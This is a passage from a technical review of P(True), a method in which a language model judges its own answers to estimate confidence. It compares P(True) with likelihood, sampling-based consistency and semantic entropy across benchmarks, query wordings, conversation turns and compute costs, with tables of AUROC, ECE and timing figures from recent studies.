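Sampling probably weakened the "Is True" score. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each method's confidence with a fitted temperature, which lowered the ECE of two-stage stated confidence on SciQ from 0.340 to 0.203. The ECE of the "Is True" probability barely changed, from 0.312 to 0.309. An answer scores exactly 0 or 1 when all its sampled verdicts agree, and rescaling cannot change those scores. The Brier scores fit this explanation, because the Brier score equals ECE when every score is 0 or 1, and the two were nearly equal on all three datasets after rescaling. The model's logits might have ranked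 these answers better, but the researchers had no access to them.

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) later found a similar result for questions about tables. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 in three models. For Gemini, it scored 0.507, while stated confidence scored 0.812. The paper concludes that the second pass destroys the model's original signal. That conclusion is too strong, because the stated number is still available after the second query. The result shows only that the True/False verdict did not carry the same information.

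Papers use "verbalized confidence" both for numbers a model gives in the same turn as its answer and for numbers it gives in a second turn. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, uses a second query in which the model sees its full response and then gives a number from 0 to 100. If such a number beats P(True), a different second-turn question worked better. The result isn't evidence that the second turn is unnecessary, since both methods use one.

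### Newer models and reasoning tasks

The gap persists in recent models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests confidence methods on reasoning problems and on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. On two of the benchmarks, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, while semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.91. P(True) was also less well calibrated in all four comparisons.

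Results differed on a third benchmark, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.374 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, worse than guessing, while P(True) reached 0.670. For Qwen3.5, the two methods were close, at 0.627 for semantic entropy and 0.609 for P(True). A second query may therefore help when agreement among samples is misleading, but one model on one benchmark is weak evidence for this. Both methods had very high ECE on this benchmark, at about 0.5 or above.

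The comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is too small to show which method works best. It used gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the confidence intervals were wide enough to cover these differences. On 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation for P(True) was 0.12. The model got almost none of these problems right, so there were few correct answers for any method to rank highly.

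P(True) has a further difficulty with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem but give the True/False verdict in a single token. Unless the query lets the model reason again or includes its earlier reasoning, the check uses far less computation than the answer did.

Some researchers ask reasoning models to state their confidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes a method that places the model's full reasoning and answer in a new turn. The model must then evaluate its thinking so far and choose one of ten confidence levels, starting with "Almost no chance". This is a double-turn method, but its score comes from the chosen level and not from a True/False verdict. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares stated confidence, consistency and a combination of the two.

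### Long answers

There is even less evidence on long factual answers. A biography of George Orwell might contain ten correct claims and one wrong date, and a single True/False verdict on the whole text would not show which claim to distrust. It is also unclear whether "True" should mean that every claim is correct or that most of them are.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes the usual solution of splitting the text into separate claims and scoring each one. Most existing methods apply to a whole generated answer, so they cannot score a claim directly. The paper adapts them, for example by generating several questions about each claim and averaging the uncertainty of the answers.

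P(True) looks easier to adapt, because a verification query can present one claim as easily as one answer. But none of the comparisons above measures how well this works. Kadavath and colleagues' results on math solutions and Python programs involve long answers, but each answer is judged as a whole, by its final result or a set of tests.

### Why the results disagree

Phalod's study and MACE both tested Qwen2.5-7B, and the better confidence method differed with the task format. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, while length-normalised likelihood had 0.555, which is close to chance. On MACE questions with one correct answer, length-corrected sequence likelihood did slightly better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.788 compared with 0.762.

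In MACE, the model writes the answer in its own words, and a high likelihood often means that it knows the fact. In ARC, other people wrote the options, so unusual phrasing can lower the likelihood of a correct one. Phalod's study also uses length-normalised likelihood to pick the answers, so some mistakes may come from phrasing rather than missing knowledge. The model could easily recognise such mistakes when asked about them directly. P(True) would then have a high AUROC on ARC without being equally good at catching mistakes in answers that the model wrote itself.

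The strength of the baseline also matters within a single format. Using summed likelihood as the baseline removes about 60% of P(True)'s AUROC advantage for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC and reverses the result on TruthfulQA. Phalod did not test consistency or semantic entropy, which beat P(True) in most of the comparisons on written answers.

Model families still differ when the questions and baseline are the same. On MACE questions with one correct answer, P(True) trailed length-corrected sequence likelihood by 4.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For the four Qwen2.5 models, it trailed by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and by less than one point for the two largest. Phalod also found that verification improved with size among Qwen models. The AUROC of P(True) on ARC rose from 0.765 for the 1.5B model to 0.886 for the 7B model, while length-normalised likelihood did not improve.

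Size alone does not explain these differences, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B but did far worse. The models also differ in their training data, tuning and how they respond to a True/False prompt, and no study covered here varies these factors one at a time.

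## Experiments that change the query, the context or the judge

In nearly all the comparisons so far, the same model gave both the answer and the verdict. A model that has wrongly learned that Tylenol contains ibuprofen may give that answer and then judge it true. The verdict's independence depends on what changes between the two steps. A separate prompt asks a new question, but the conversation in which the model answered may still be in its context. A separate context contains only the question and the answer, but the model's knowledge stays the same. A separate model has different knowledge, although two models trained on similar text can share a misconception.

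### Two wordings of one query

Phalod tested two versions of the verification query that differ only in their opening sentence. The default asks the model whether its proposed answer is correct, and the other presents the task as auditing an answer. On ARC-Challenge, the choice changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B (0.667 and 0.665) but raised AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

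That is enough to change the conclusion about the smaller model. Length-normalised likelihood had an AUROC of 0.611 on the same answers. With the default wording, P(True) did worse than this, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.120 to −0.008) excludes zero. With the audit wording, the interval runs from −0.046 to 0.063, so the two methods are indistinguishable. Other wordings could shift the score further, and choosing the best one on the test questions would overstate the method's performance.

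### The language of the query

Yeom and colleagues independently varied the language of the question, the language in which the model had to answer, and the language of the verification query. They used English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, with 960 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA; MMMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam; and LSQA, a new set of short-answer questions about particular cultures. Each of the ten models gave 36 answers per question and judged each answer six times, for about 6.2 million verdicts.

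Only the verification query changes between the six verdicts on an answer, so any difference in P(True) comes from the query. The differences were small on average, with AUROC varying by at most 0.02 across query languages and ECE by at most 0.04. French had the lowest ECE on all three sets.

Single answers could change far more. In one case, a model correctly answered an English question about the date of the Great Fire of London, but wrote the answer in French:

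| Language of the verification query | P(True) |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 |
| Hindi | 0.00000003 |

Yeom and colleagues picked this answer because it had the widest range of the 109 they compared, so it is not typical. It still shows that P(True) can depend on something irrelevant to whether the answer is right. The permitted replies stayed in English, and mixing languages may account for part of the effect.

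The query language also changed how the models ranked. With everything in English, Llama 3.2 3B had the second-best ECE of the ten models. It dropped to ninth when the queries were in the other languages, even though the questions and requested answers stayed in English.

The other two languages mostly affected accuracy. On MMMLU, models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, although translation errors probably inflate this gap. On LSQA and TriviaQA, requesting the answer in the language of either the question or the verification query improved ranking, raising AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03, but did not improve calibration.

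### Asking whether the evidence settles the answer

A verdict can ignore other possible answers when the question is which drug someone can take for a headache, because acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both right. But suppose a doctor asks which drug a patient took, and the patient's notes contain only "took an over-the-counter headache drug". Both drugs fit the notes, but only one is the right answer, so a high score for acetaminophen would be a mistake.

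Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, propose a confidence score called P(Sufficient). They ask the model whether the information given so far is enough to conclude that the correct answer is exactly the proposed one. The model replies A for yes or B for no, and the score is the probability of A. The "no" option explicitly includes cases where the information allows other answers.

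They tested it on two guessing games, one about everyday objects and one about cities. Two language models generated the games. One received a secret object or city and gave a hint at each turn, and the other guessed and reported whether other answers still fitted. A game ended when the guess was right and the guesser considered it the only possible answer. The researchers discarded games that never reached that point, which left 226 objects and 223 cities. The models under test then read these fixed conversations, made a guess at each turn and received a confidence query about it.

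In one game, the hints after four turns are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in the southeast of the continent. The secret city is Bogor in Indonesia, but Kuala Lumpur fits as well.

The researchers measured calibration with InfoECE, which groups guesses by how far the game has progressed. It compares average confidence with accuracy at each stage and averages the gaps. Lower is better, on a scale from 0 to 100:

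| Model | P(True), objects | P(Sufficient), objects | P(True), cities | P(Sufficient), cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0 | 41.1 | 67.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 13.1 | 80.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.7 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.1 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 28.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B guessed the right city only 18.6% of the time, so a gap of 80 points means its P(True) was close to 1 throughout the game. A coherent P(True) would have started low, because only one city is right and many fit the early hints. The model's P(True) apparently measured whether a guess was consistent with the hints rather than whether it was correct. Asking directly about alternatives mostly avoided this problem.

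The paper's figures for the Llama models conflict. An appendix reports an InfoECE for the 70B model's P(Sufficient) of 40.3 on objects and 34.7 on cities, close to the 8B figures above, and reports much lower values for the 8B model. The two models are probably swapped in one of the two places. A separate test supports the figures above, because the 70B model's average P(Sufficient) was much closer to its accuracy than the 8B model's was to its own.

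P(Sufficient) also beat P(True) in seven of eight comparisons on two sets of quiz questions whose clues get easier. These questions have one answer from the start, and consistency was better calibrated than P(Sufficient) on them in five of the eight cases.

InfoECE is a lenient test because a score can get an InfoECE of 0 by giving every guess the average accuracy for its stage, which doesn't separate right guesses from wrong ones made at the same stage. It is also an odd way to evaluate P(Sufficient). If two cities remain and the model picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of being right, but an ideal P(Sufficient) would be near 0 because the evidence doesn't settle the answer. As an estimate of correctness, that would be badly underconfident.

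### Uninformative hints

A score might rise during a game simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with one that contains no useful information, such as the fact that the city has buildings. These are the average scores for the city game, out of 100:

| Model | Score | Before the hint | After an uninformative hint | After a real hint |
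|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(Sufficient) | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(True) | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | P(True) | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | P(Sufficient) | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(True) | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | P(Sufficient) | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

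P(True) rose sharply after an uninformative hint in two of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose more than it did after a real hint. P(Sufficient) never rose by more than 1.7 points, and in three models it fell by at least 11 points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues take these drops as confirmation that P(Sufficient) tracks evidence, but an uninformative hint leaves the evidence unchanged, so an accurate score should not change either. The model may be judging the latest hint instead of all the evidence so far. Qwen2.5 72B is a clearer exception to their claim, because a real hint lowered its P(Sufficient) slightly more than an uninformative one did.

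P(Sufficient) would also be the wrong score for the original headache question. The model would have to reply that acetaminophen isn't the only possible answer, so a good answer would score low. Even the Tylenol question is a poor fit, since the query restricts the model to the information in the prompt, which doesn't mention the ingredient. P(Sufficient) makes sense when the prompt contains the evidence and the user needs to know whether that evidence leaves only one possible answer.

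### Marking the answer as the model's own

The chat format labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, which gives a model one clue about who wrote an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this label affects confidence. They put the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's message, then asked whether it was correct.

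The experiment used six chat models and MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. P(True) was higher in every model when the answer was in the assistant's message, by an average of 0.158. The increase ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. Stated percentages rose by 0.181 on average. The increase was largest, at 0.268, when the model chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

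The researchers tested all four options for every question rather than answers the models had written, so the experiment shows the effect of the label and not of actual authorship. Three quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and average confidence should have been 0.25. Anything that lowers an overconfident score helps under those conditions, and moving the answer to the user's message did reduce the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average. The benefit could be smaller for answers a model would give itself, because those may be right much more often. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 79.3% of these questions right.

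Moving the answer into the user's message takes no extra compute, but it does not remove overconfidence. The MACE query already does this, and P(True) for Llama 3.1 70B was still 31.2 points too high on single-answer questions. Chat training itself seems to matter more for some models. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE of P(True) was 0.043 before chat training and 0.318 after it, with the chat format in use.

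### Earlier messages in the conversation

In a real conversation, the user may react to the answer before the system checks it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 TriviaQA questions and then sent one of four replies, in which the user asked again, agreed, insisted on a wrong alternative, or insisted on the correct answer.

P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. When the user insisted on a wrong alternative, it fell by about 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 in the cases where the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Tran interprets this as a reaction to being contradicted, but a good confidence score should also fall when the model has just adopted a wrong answer. Tran reports that P(True) ranked answers well both before and after the reply, which fits this second explanation.

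Sequence likelihood can also mislead in the same situation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade Llama 3.1 8B to change its answers. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose afterwards, the model had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

P(True) also became less well calibrated in their tests, with its ECE rising after the persuasive message in eight of nine cases across three models and three sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.314 to 0.383. Tran used the same model and question set but found that a user's reply left the ECE of P(True) about the same. The two studies used different messages, and persuasion can also raise ECE without changing P(True), by making the answers less accurate.

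Starting a new conversation removes this pressure but doesn't give the model new knowledge. Tran collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when the user asked again. Asking the question in a fresh chat corrected none of them, while supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. This shows that a separate context alone can leave an error intact, although Tran selected errors that the model had already repeated, and the test measured new answers rather than verdicts on existing ones.

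### Reasoning before the verdict

Models usually answer a True/False query in one token. Letting them reason first might help them catch mistakes, but it takes more computation. The closest test is again by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who showed models their proposed answers and asked for a confidence number from 0 to 100 instead of a True/False verdict. They compared asking for the number alone with telling the model to think step by step first.

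Reasoning made calibration worse in 11 of 16 comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B on the city game, InfoECE rose from 48.7 to 71.8. The improvements were smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same game, for example, InfoECE fell from 74.9 to 70.3.

At least one of the figures is probably wrong. On one set of quiz questions, reasoning reportedly raised the InfoECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 39.1 to 96.0. The model was right 48.3% of the time, so a gap that large would require accuracy near 0 or 100% at almost every stage, with confidence at the opposite extreme. But in the same table, confidence tends to rise as the clues get easier. Reasoning made calibration worse in 8 of the 13 comparisons that remain after excluding this figure and two others above 80. The models date from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

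Yeom and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched on, but they read the verdict before the model could write any reasoning, so this did not test reasoning either. AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, and the median P(True) from 1.000 to 0.516. ECE improved from 0.236 to 0.143, but only because accuracy was about 50%, which makes scores near 0.5 look well calibrated. Thinking mode therefore needs a separate method that reads the verdict after the reasoning ends.

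### A different judge

Another model can judge the answer instead of the one that wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better judges of answers from models of other sizes, so part of the benefit may come from using a stronger model rather than a different one.

A different model also makes its own mistakes. Yeom and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to grade text, to label answers as correct or incorrect. This was easier than verification because the judge could see the correct answer, but it still disagreed with human reviewers on about a fifth of the answers. On MMMLU, it accepted 66.0% of the answers, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. For MMMLU, the researchers replaced the judge with a program that compares the chosen option with the correct one. If they had kept the judge, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions would have shrunk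 from 19.8 points to 3.8.

The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models in the study, but it did not favour that model. On a sample of LSQA and TriviaQA answers, it accepted 20 percentage points fewer of Qwen2.5-14B's answers than the reviewers did, the largest shortfall for any model.

### A judge trained on graded answers

Training offers another way to change the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that Kapoor and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give better-calibrated P(True) scores. Their own method, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small neural network, called a probe, to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The training data are graded answers from several turns of conversation. MTCal works without a verification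 query but requires access to the hidden states.

For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was much lower with the trained probe than with P(True):

| Questions | P(True), first answer | P(True), after persuasion | MTCal, first answer | MTCal, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.229 | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| SciQ | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions | 0.328 | 0.435 | 0.052 | 0.061 |

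Most of the probe's advantage may come from better scaling rather than better detection of errors. On TriviaQA, P(True) had a Brier score of 0.255 over all turns, compared with 0.200 for the probe. The Brier score includes calibration error, and P(True)'s overall ECE of 0.233 accounts for at least 0.233², or about 0.054, of its 0.255. Correcting the scale would therefore lower P(True)'s score to roughly 0.201, almost level with the probe. Like the probe, this correction would need graded answers, but it would need far less training.

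A trained probe may also learn to track something other than correctness. Tran trained one on the first answers in each conversation and tracked its score as the conversation continued. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, the score rose for 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe followed whichever answer the model was sticking with. The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama 3 8B, but none from the four other models. MTCal's training includes later turns, which might help it avoid this problem.

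### Does the verdict repeat the error or add information?

*The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), which tested models on Indian riddles, provides the strongest evidence that self-judgement repeats the generator's errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.09% of the riddles and then replied "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each of its answers was correct. It confirmed every correct answer but rejected only 4.34% of the wrong ones. These verdicts were nearly useless, since discarding the rejected answers would raise accuracy only from 39.1% to 40.2%. The test used written verdicts, and the probability of "Yes" might have separated correct from wrong answers better.

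The near-chance results for P(True) on questions about tables support the same conclusion. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* also cites a 2025 study by Ma and Zhao in which yes-or-no self-assessment of SQL queries had an AUROC of only 0.524.

Some evidence, however, suggests that P(True) adds information beyond the scores from the answering step. For Qwen2.5 32B on the mixed MACE questions, it ranked answers better than all of those scores, leading the best single-turn method by 3.2 points. Phalod's ARC result for Qwen2.5-7B is weaker evidence, because P(True)'s lead there is only over likelihood.

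The persistent errors in Tran's study suggest that a model can repeat an answer despite having some information that it may be wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B had the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong and on 62% of those it kept getting right. Used as a confidence score, this choice would have an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than chance, but a system that followed it would also withhold most of the correct answers.

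P(True) may catch errors that consistency misses even if its AUROC is lower. A direct test would use only questions on which all 20 sampled answers agree. Consistency is 1 for all of these questions, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. If P(True) has an AUROC above 0.5 within that group, the second query adds information that the samples do not contain.

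## What the extra inference pass costs

A model has to process more text to check a short answer than to write one. The check is still quick, because the model reads nearly all of that text and generates only one token. The extra pass takes more computation than sequence likelihood, which adds almost none, but it can take less than consistency or semantic entropy, which can require generating 20 answers.

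### Reading and generating

An inference pass starts with prefill, in which the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process them in parallel. Generating the reply, called decoding, is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run again for every token.

Reading and generation need similar amounts of arithmetic per token, but generation takes longer. Each run of the model has to move its parameters from memory to the processor. In reading, one transfer serves many tokens, while a single reply needs a new transfer for every token generated. Servers reduce this waste by generating several replies at once. Even so, *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) identifies token-by-token generation as the main overhead of semantic entropy, which typically takes 5 to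 20 samples.

Verification also makes the user wait longer, because the query can't start until the answer is finished. Extra samples don't depend on the answer, so a server with spare capacity can generate them alongside the answer, though it can only compare their meanings afterwards.

### Reusing a stored prompt opening

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. In most models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so a server can store them and reuse them for another prompt that starts with the same text. This is called prefix caching. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, even if the prompts match again later.

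The layout of the verification query determines how much of it the server can reuse. The MACE query puts the system prompt and the instruction, which never change, before the question, so the server can reuse them. The short output-format section comes after the answer, so the model must process it again for each query. Commercial services may set a minimum length for stored text, which a short template might not reach.

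Another option is to continue the original conversation and add the verification instruction at the end. The server can then reuse its cached computation for the question and answer, but must still process the instruction. This saves the most when the answer is long or the prompt contains documents. But the answer stays in the assistant's message, where models tend to give it a higher P(True).

### What each method adds

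The table shows the work each method adds to a single answer, assuming that the original answer counts as one of the 20 samples and that the server processes a prompt only once when it generates several replies to it.

| Method | Extra reading | Extra generation | Comparisons of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | None | None | None |
| Number stated with the answer | A short instruction | A few tokens | None |
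| P(True) from logits | One verification query | One token | None |
| Self-Ask | One verification query | A few tokens | None |
| Sampled P(True) | One verification query | One token per verdict | None |
| P(True) with a candidate list | One longer verification query | The other candidates and one token | Only to remove duplicates |
| Consistency | None | 19 answers | Up to 190 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 19 answers | Up to 190 |
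| Semantic Confidence Aggregation, no threshold | None | 19 answers | None |

In the MACE study, Wang and colleagues graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0, so all 20 samples were extra. Sampled P(True) also uses more input tokens if a service can't return several replies to one prompt, because the program has to resend the whole query for each verdict.

Including a list of sampled answers in the prompt removes much of P(True)'s compute advantage, unless the system already has the samples for another purpose. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a version of P(True), for a system that answers from retrieved documents, that needs several sampled answers plus one more call. The prompt for that call is very long because it contains solved examples, the retrieved passages and the sampled answers.

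### A short answer and a long one

Suppose, for illustration, that a question has 40 tokens, its answer has 8, and the verification template has 110. Answering takes 48 tokens. Verification adds 159 for the template, the question, the answer and a one-token verdict. If the server has stored the whole template, verification adds only 49 new tokens, or slightly more with a layout like the MACE query's.

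Now suppose the answer includes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the verification query repeats all of it:

| Step | Short answer: read | Short answer: generated | Long answer: read | Long answer: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 40 | 8 | 40 | 1,000 |
| P(True) | 158 | 1 | 1,150 | 1 |
| P(True), template stored | 48 | 1 | 1,040 | 1 |
| 19 more samples | 0 | 152 | 0 | 19,000 |

For the short answer, verification adds 159 tokens and sampling adds 152. The model only has to read almost all of the verification tokens, but it has to generate all of the sampling tokens. If a service charged four times as much for a generated token as for one the model reads, verification would cost 2.3 times as much as the answer and sampling 8.4 times as much.

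For the long answer, verification would cost 0.29 times as much as the answer, while sampling would cost 19 times as much. Showing the model only the final 8-token answer would cost even less, but it could not check the reasoning. Letting the model reason for another 1,000 tokens before its verdict would remove most of the saving, because the check would cost more than the answer.

These figures exclude the comparisons of meaning. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and testing whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes up to 380 runs of the comparison model. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group can reduce this number. If all 20 answers agree, 19 comparisons are enough.

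The amount of computation also depends on which model compares the answers. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) uses DeBERTa, which is far smaller than a typical chat model, to test whether answers imply each other. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o. If each GPT-4o comparison took 100 tokens, 190 comparisons would take 19,000, more than 100 times as many as the verification query for the short answer.

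### Measured run times

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed P(True) and other methods on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For semantic entropy, they drew five samples in addition to the original answer. The table gives the range across the six models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions. The added time is relative to answering alone.

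| Method | Added time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected sequence likelihood | 0.02–0.05% | 0.697–0.760 |
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.5–2.6% | 0.767–0.827 |
| P(True) from a single answer | 7–14% | 0.488–0.727 |
| Semantic entropy | 248–324% | 0.743–0.811 |

P(True) adds far less time than one might expect from the token counts in the worked example, which is consistent with models reading tokens faster than they generate them. It took an average of 7 to 17 milliseconds per question, compared with about 250 to 490 for semantic entropy. These averages are from a run on powerful GPUs and do not show how long a single user would wait on a busy server.

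Sampling the five extra answers also took less time than their token count suggests, adding 2.4 to 3.0 times the original answering time rather than five times. Sampling accounted for most of the time that semantic entropy added. Comparing the answers' meanings accounted for only 3% to 8% of it, because a small model made the comparisons. Even so, in five of the six models, the comparisons took longer than the whole P(True) check.

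P(True) took little extra computation, but its results did not justify even that. Cao and colleagues also tested TriviaQA and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, which gives 18 combinations of model and question set. Likelihood without length correction beat P(True) in all 18. P(True) beat length-corrected likelihood in only one, Qwen2.5-14B on Natural Questions, where P(True) scored 0.725, length-corrected likelihood 0.708, and uncorrected likelihood 0.748.

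With Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, P(True) compared well with semantic entropy but not with length-corrected likelihood. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy (0.869 versus 0.832) and took less than a tenth of the time. Length-corrected likelihood had an AUROC of 0.881, and computing it for all 9,960 questions took 0.17 seconds.

Semantic Token Clustering, which Cao and colleagues propose, improves on likelihood without a second query. It groups tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", and adds up their probabilities at each step of the answer. The grouping takes up to 34 minutes, but only once per model. The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) in all 18 combinations. It requires access to the model's internal representations of tokens, so it doesn't work with most commercial models. It also isn't designed to merge different valid answers, such as acetaminophen and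 ibuprofen.

Single-turn methods can also be slow. Claim Conditioned Probability, one of the single-turn methods in the study, uses a separate model to compare the meanings of possible tokens, and it took 7 to 14 times as long as P(True) on Natural Questions.

Run times also vary with the task and the hardware. *RePPL* (2025) reports about 0.65 seconds per question on TriviaQA and 2.6 seconds on SQuAD for its own method, which draws 10 samples. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B on two consumer graphics cards.

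### Does stability cost an extra pass?

Wang and colleagues write that double-turn methods are stable but require an additional inference pass per question. They therefore take more computation than sequence likelihood or a number stated with the answer. But six of the nine single-turn methods in the study, including consistency and semantic entropy, use 20 sampled answers, which usually takes more computation than a single logit-based P(True) query.

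Semantic Confidence Aggregation also needs 20 answers, although Wang and colleagues present it as a single-turn method that is competitive with double-turn methods. The table compares this method and P(True) with length-corrected likelihood on the mixed MACE questions. AUROC is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the brackets show the gain or loss against likelihood.

| Model | Likelihood, no extra pass | P(True) from logits, one extra pass | Semantic Confidence Aggregation, 20 answers |
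|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 71.0 (−4.4) | 77.1 (+1.7) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 75.1 (−0.9) | 77.1 (+1.1) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.1 | 77.0 (+3.9) | 73.8 (+0.7) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.4 | 76.3 (−1.1) | 78.4 (+1.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 | 68.5 (−6.9) | 77.8 (+2.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 66.7 (−7.1) | 76.7 (+2.9) |

The extra pass improves ranking only for Qwen2.5 32B. Sampling 20 answers helps in every model, but by less than 3 points. Consistency also uses 20 samples but ranks answers worse than likelihood in all four Qwen models, so extra samples don't guarantee an improvement.

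Twenty samples may also be more than necessary. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, consistency and semantic entropy reached an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75 on questions about tables with five samples from Llama 3.3 70B. In the short worked example, generating four more answers to reach five would add only 32 generated tokens and at most 10 comparisons.

Small samples can miss some of the meanings a model would produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) find in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy calculated by counting samples is too low for this reason. They estimate how many meanings the samples have missed and correct the entropy, which makes it more accurate when there are few samples.

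### When the pass is worth buying

A verification pass is worth buying if it improves decisions over the best score that is already available, by enough to cover its cost. Let $e_{\text{free}}$ be the number of wrong answers shown per question with the best free score, and $e_{\text{check}}$ the number with P(True) when the system shows the same share of answers. If one wrong answer costs $L$ and one pass costs $c$, the pass pays for itself when

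$$L\,(e_{\text{free}} - e_{\text{check}}) > c$$

The benefit of the extra pass depends on the share of answers shown. In Phalod's results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, when the system answers half the questions, 14.8% of its answers are wrong with summed likelihood and 12.1% with P(True). Over 1,000 questions, P(True) would reduce the number of wrong answers from about 74 to 60, or by one for every 74 extra passes. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 74 passes of 159 tokens each would cost about one cent.

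When the system answers 80% of the questions, P(True) has a higher error rate than summed likelihood, so the extra pass wouldn't be worth running even if it took no compute. P(True) lets the system answer more questions than summed likelihood when errors are limited to 10%, but slightly fewer when the limit is 20% (66.6% against 67.9%). On some questions the two scores apply to different answers, so these figures don't isolate the value of the verdict.

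*SeSE* (2025), which proposes another sampling method, argues that in safety-critical tasks the harm from a hallucination should outweigh the extra compute needed to sample several answers. A large $L$ justifies using more compute to get a better score, but it also makes a worse score more harmful, so we still need evidence that the extra compute prevents errors.

The case for a second query is stronger when a service returns only text, because sequence likelihood is unavailable. The best score without another query may then be the confidence the model states with its answer. On the mixed MACE questions, sampled P(True) beat stated confidence by 7.7 to 13.2 points of AUROC across the six models with published results. Self-Ask, which needs only one reply, beat it by 4.2 to 8.8 points. Consistency also works with text alone and ranked answers better than both methods in all six models, but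 it required 20 answers.

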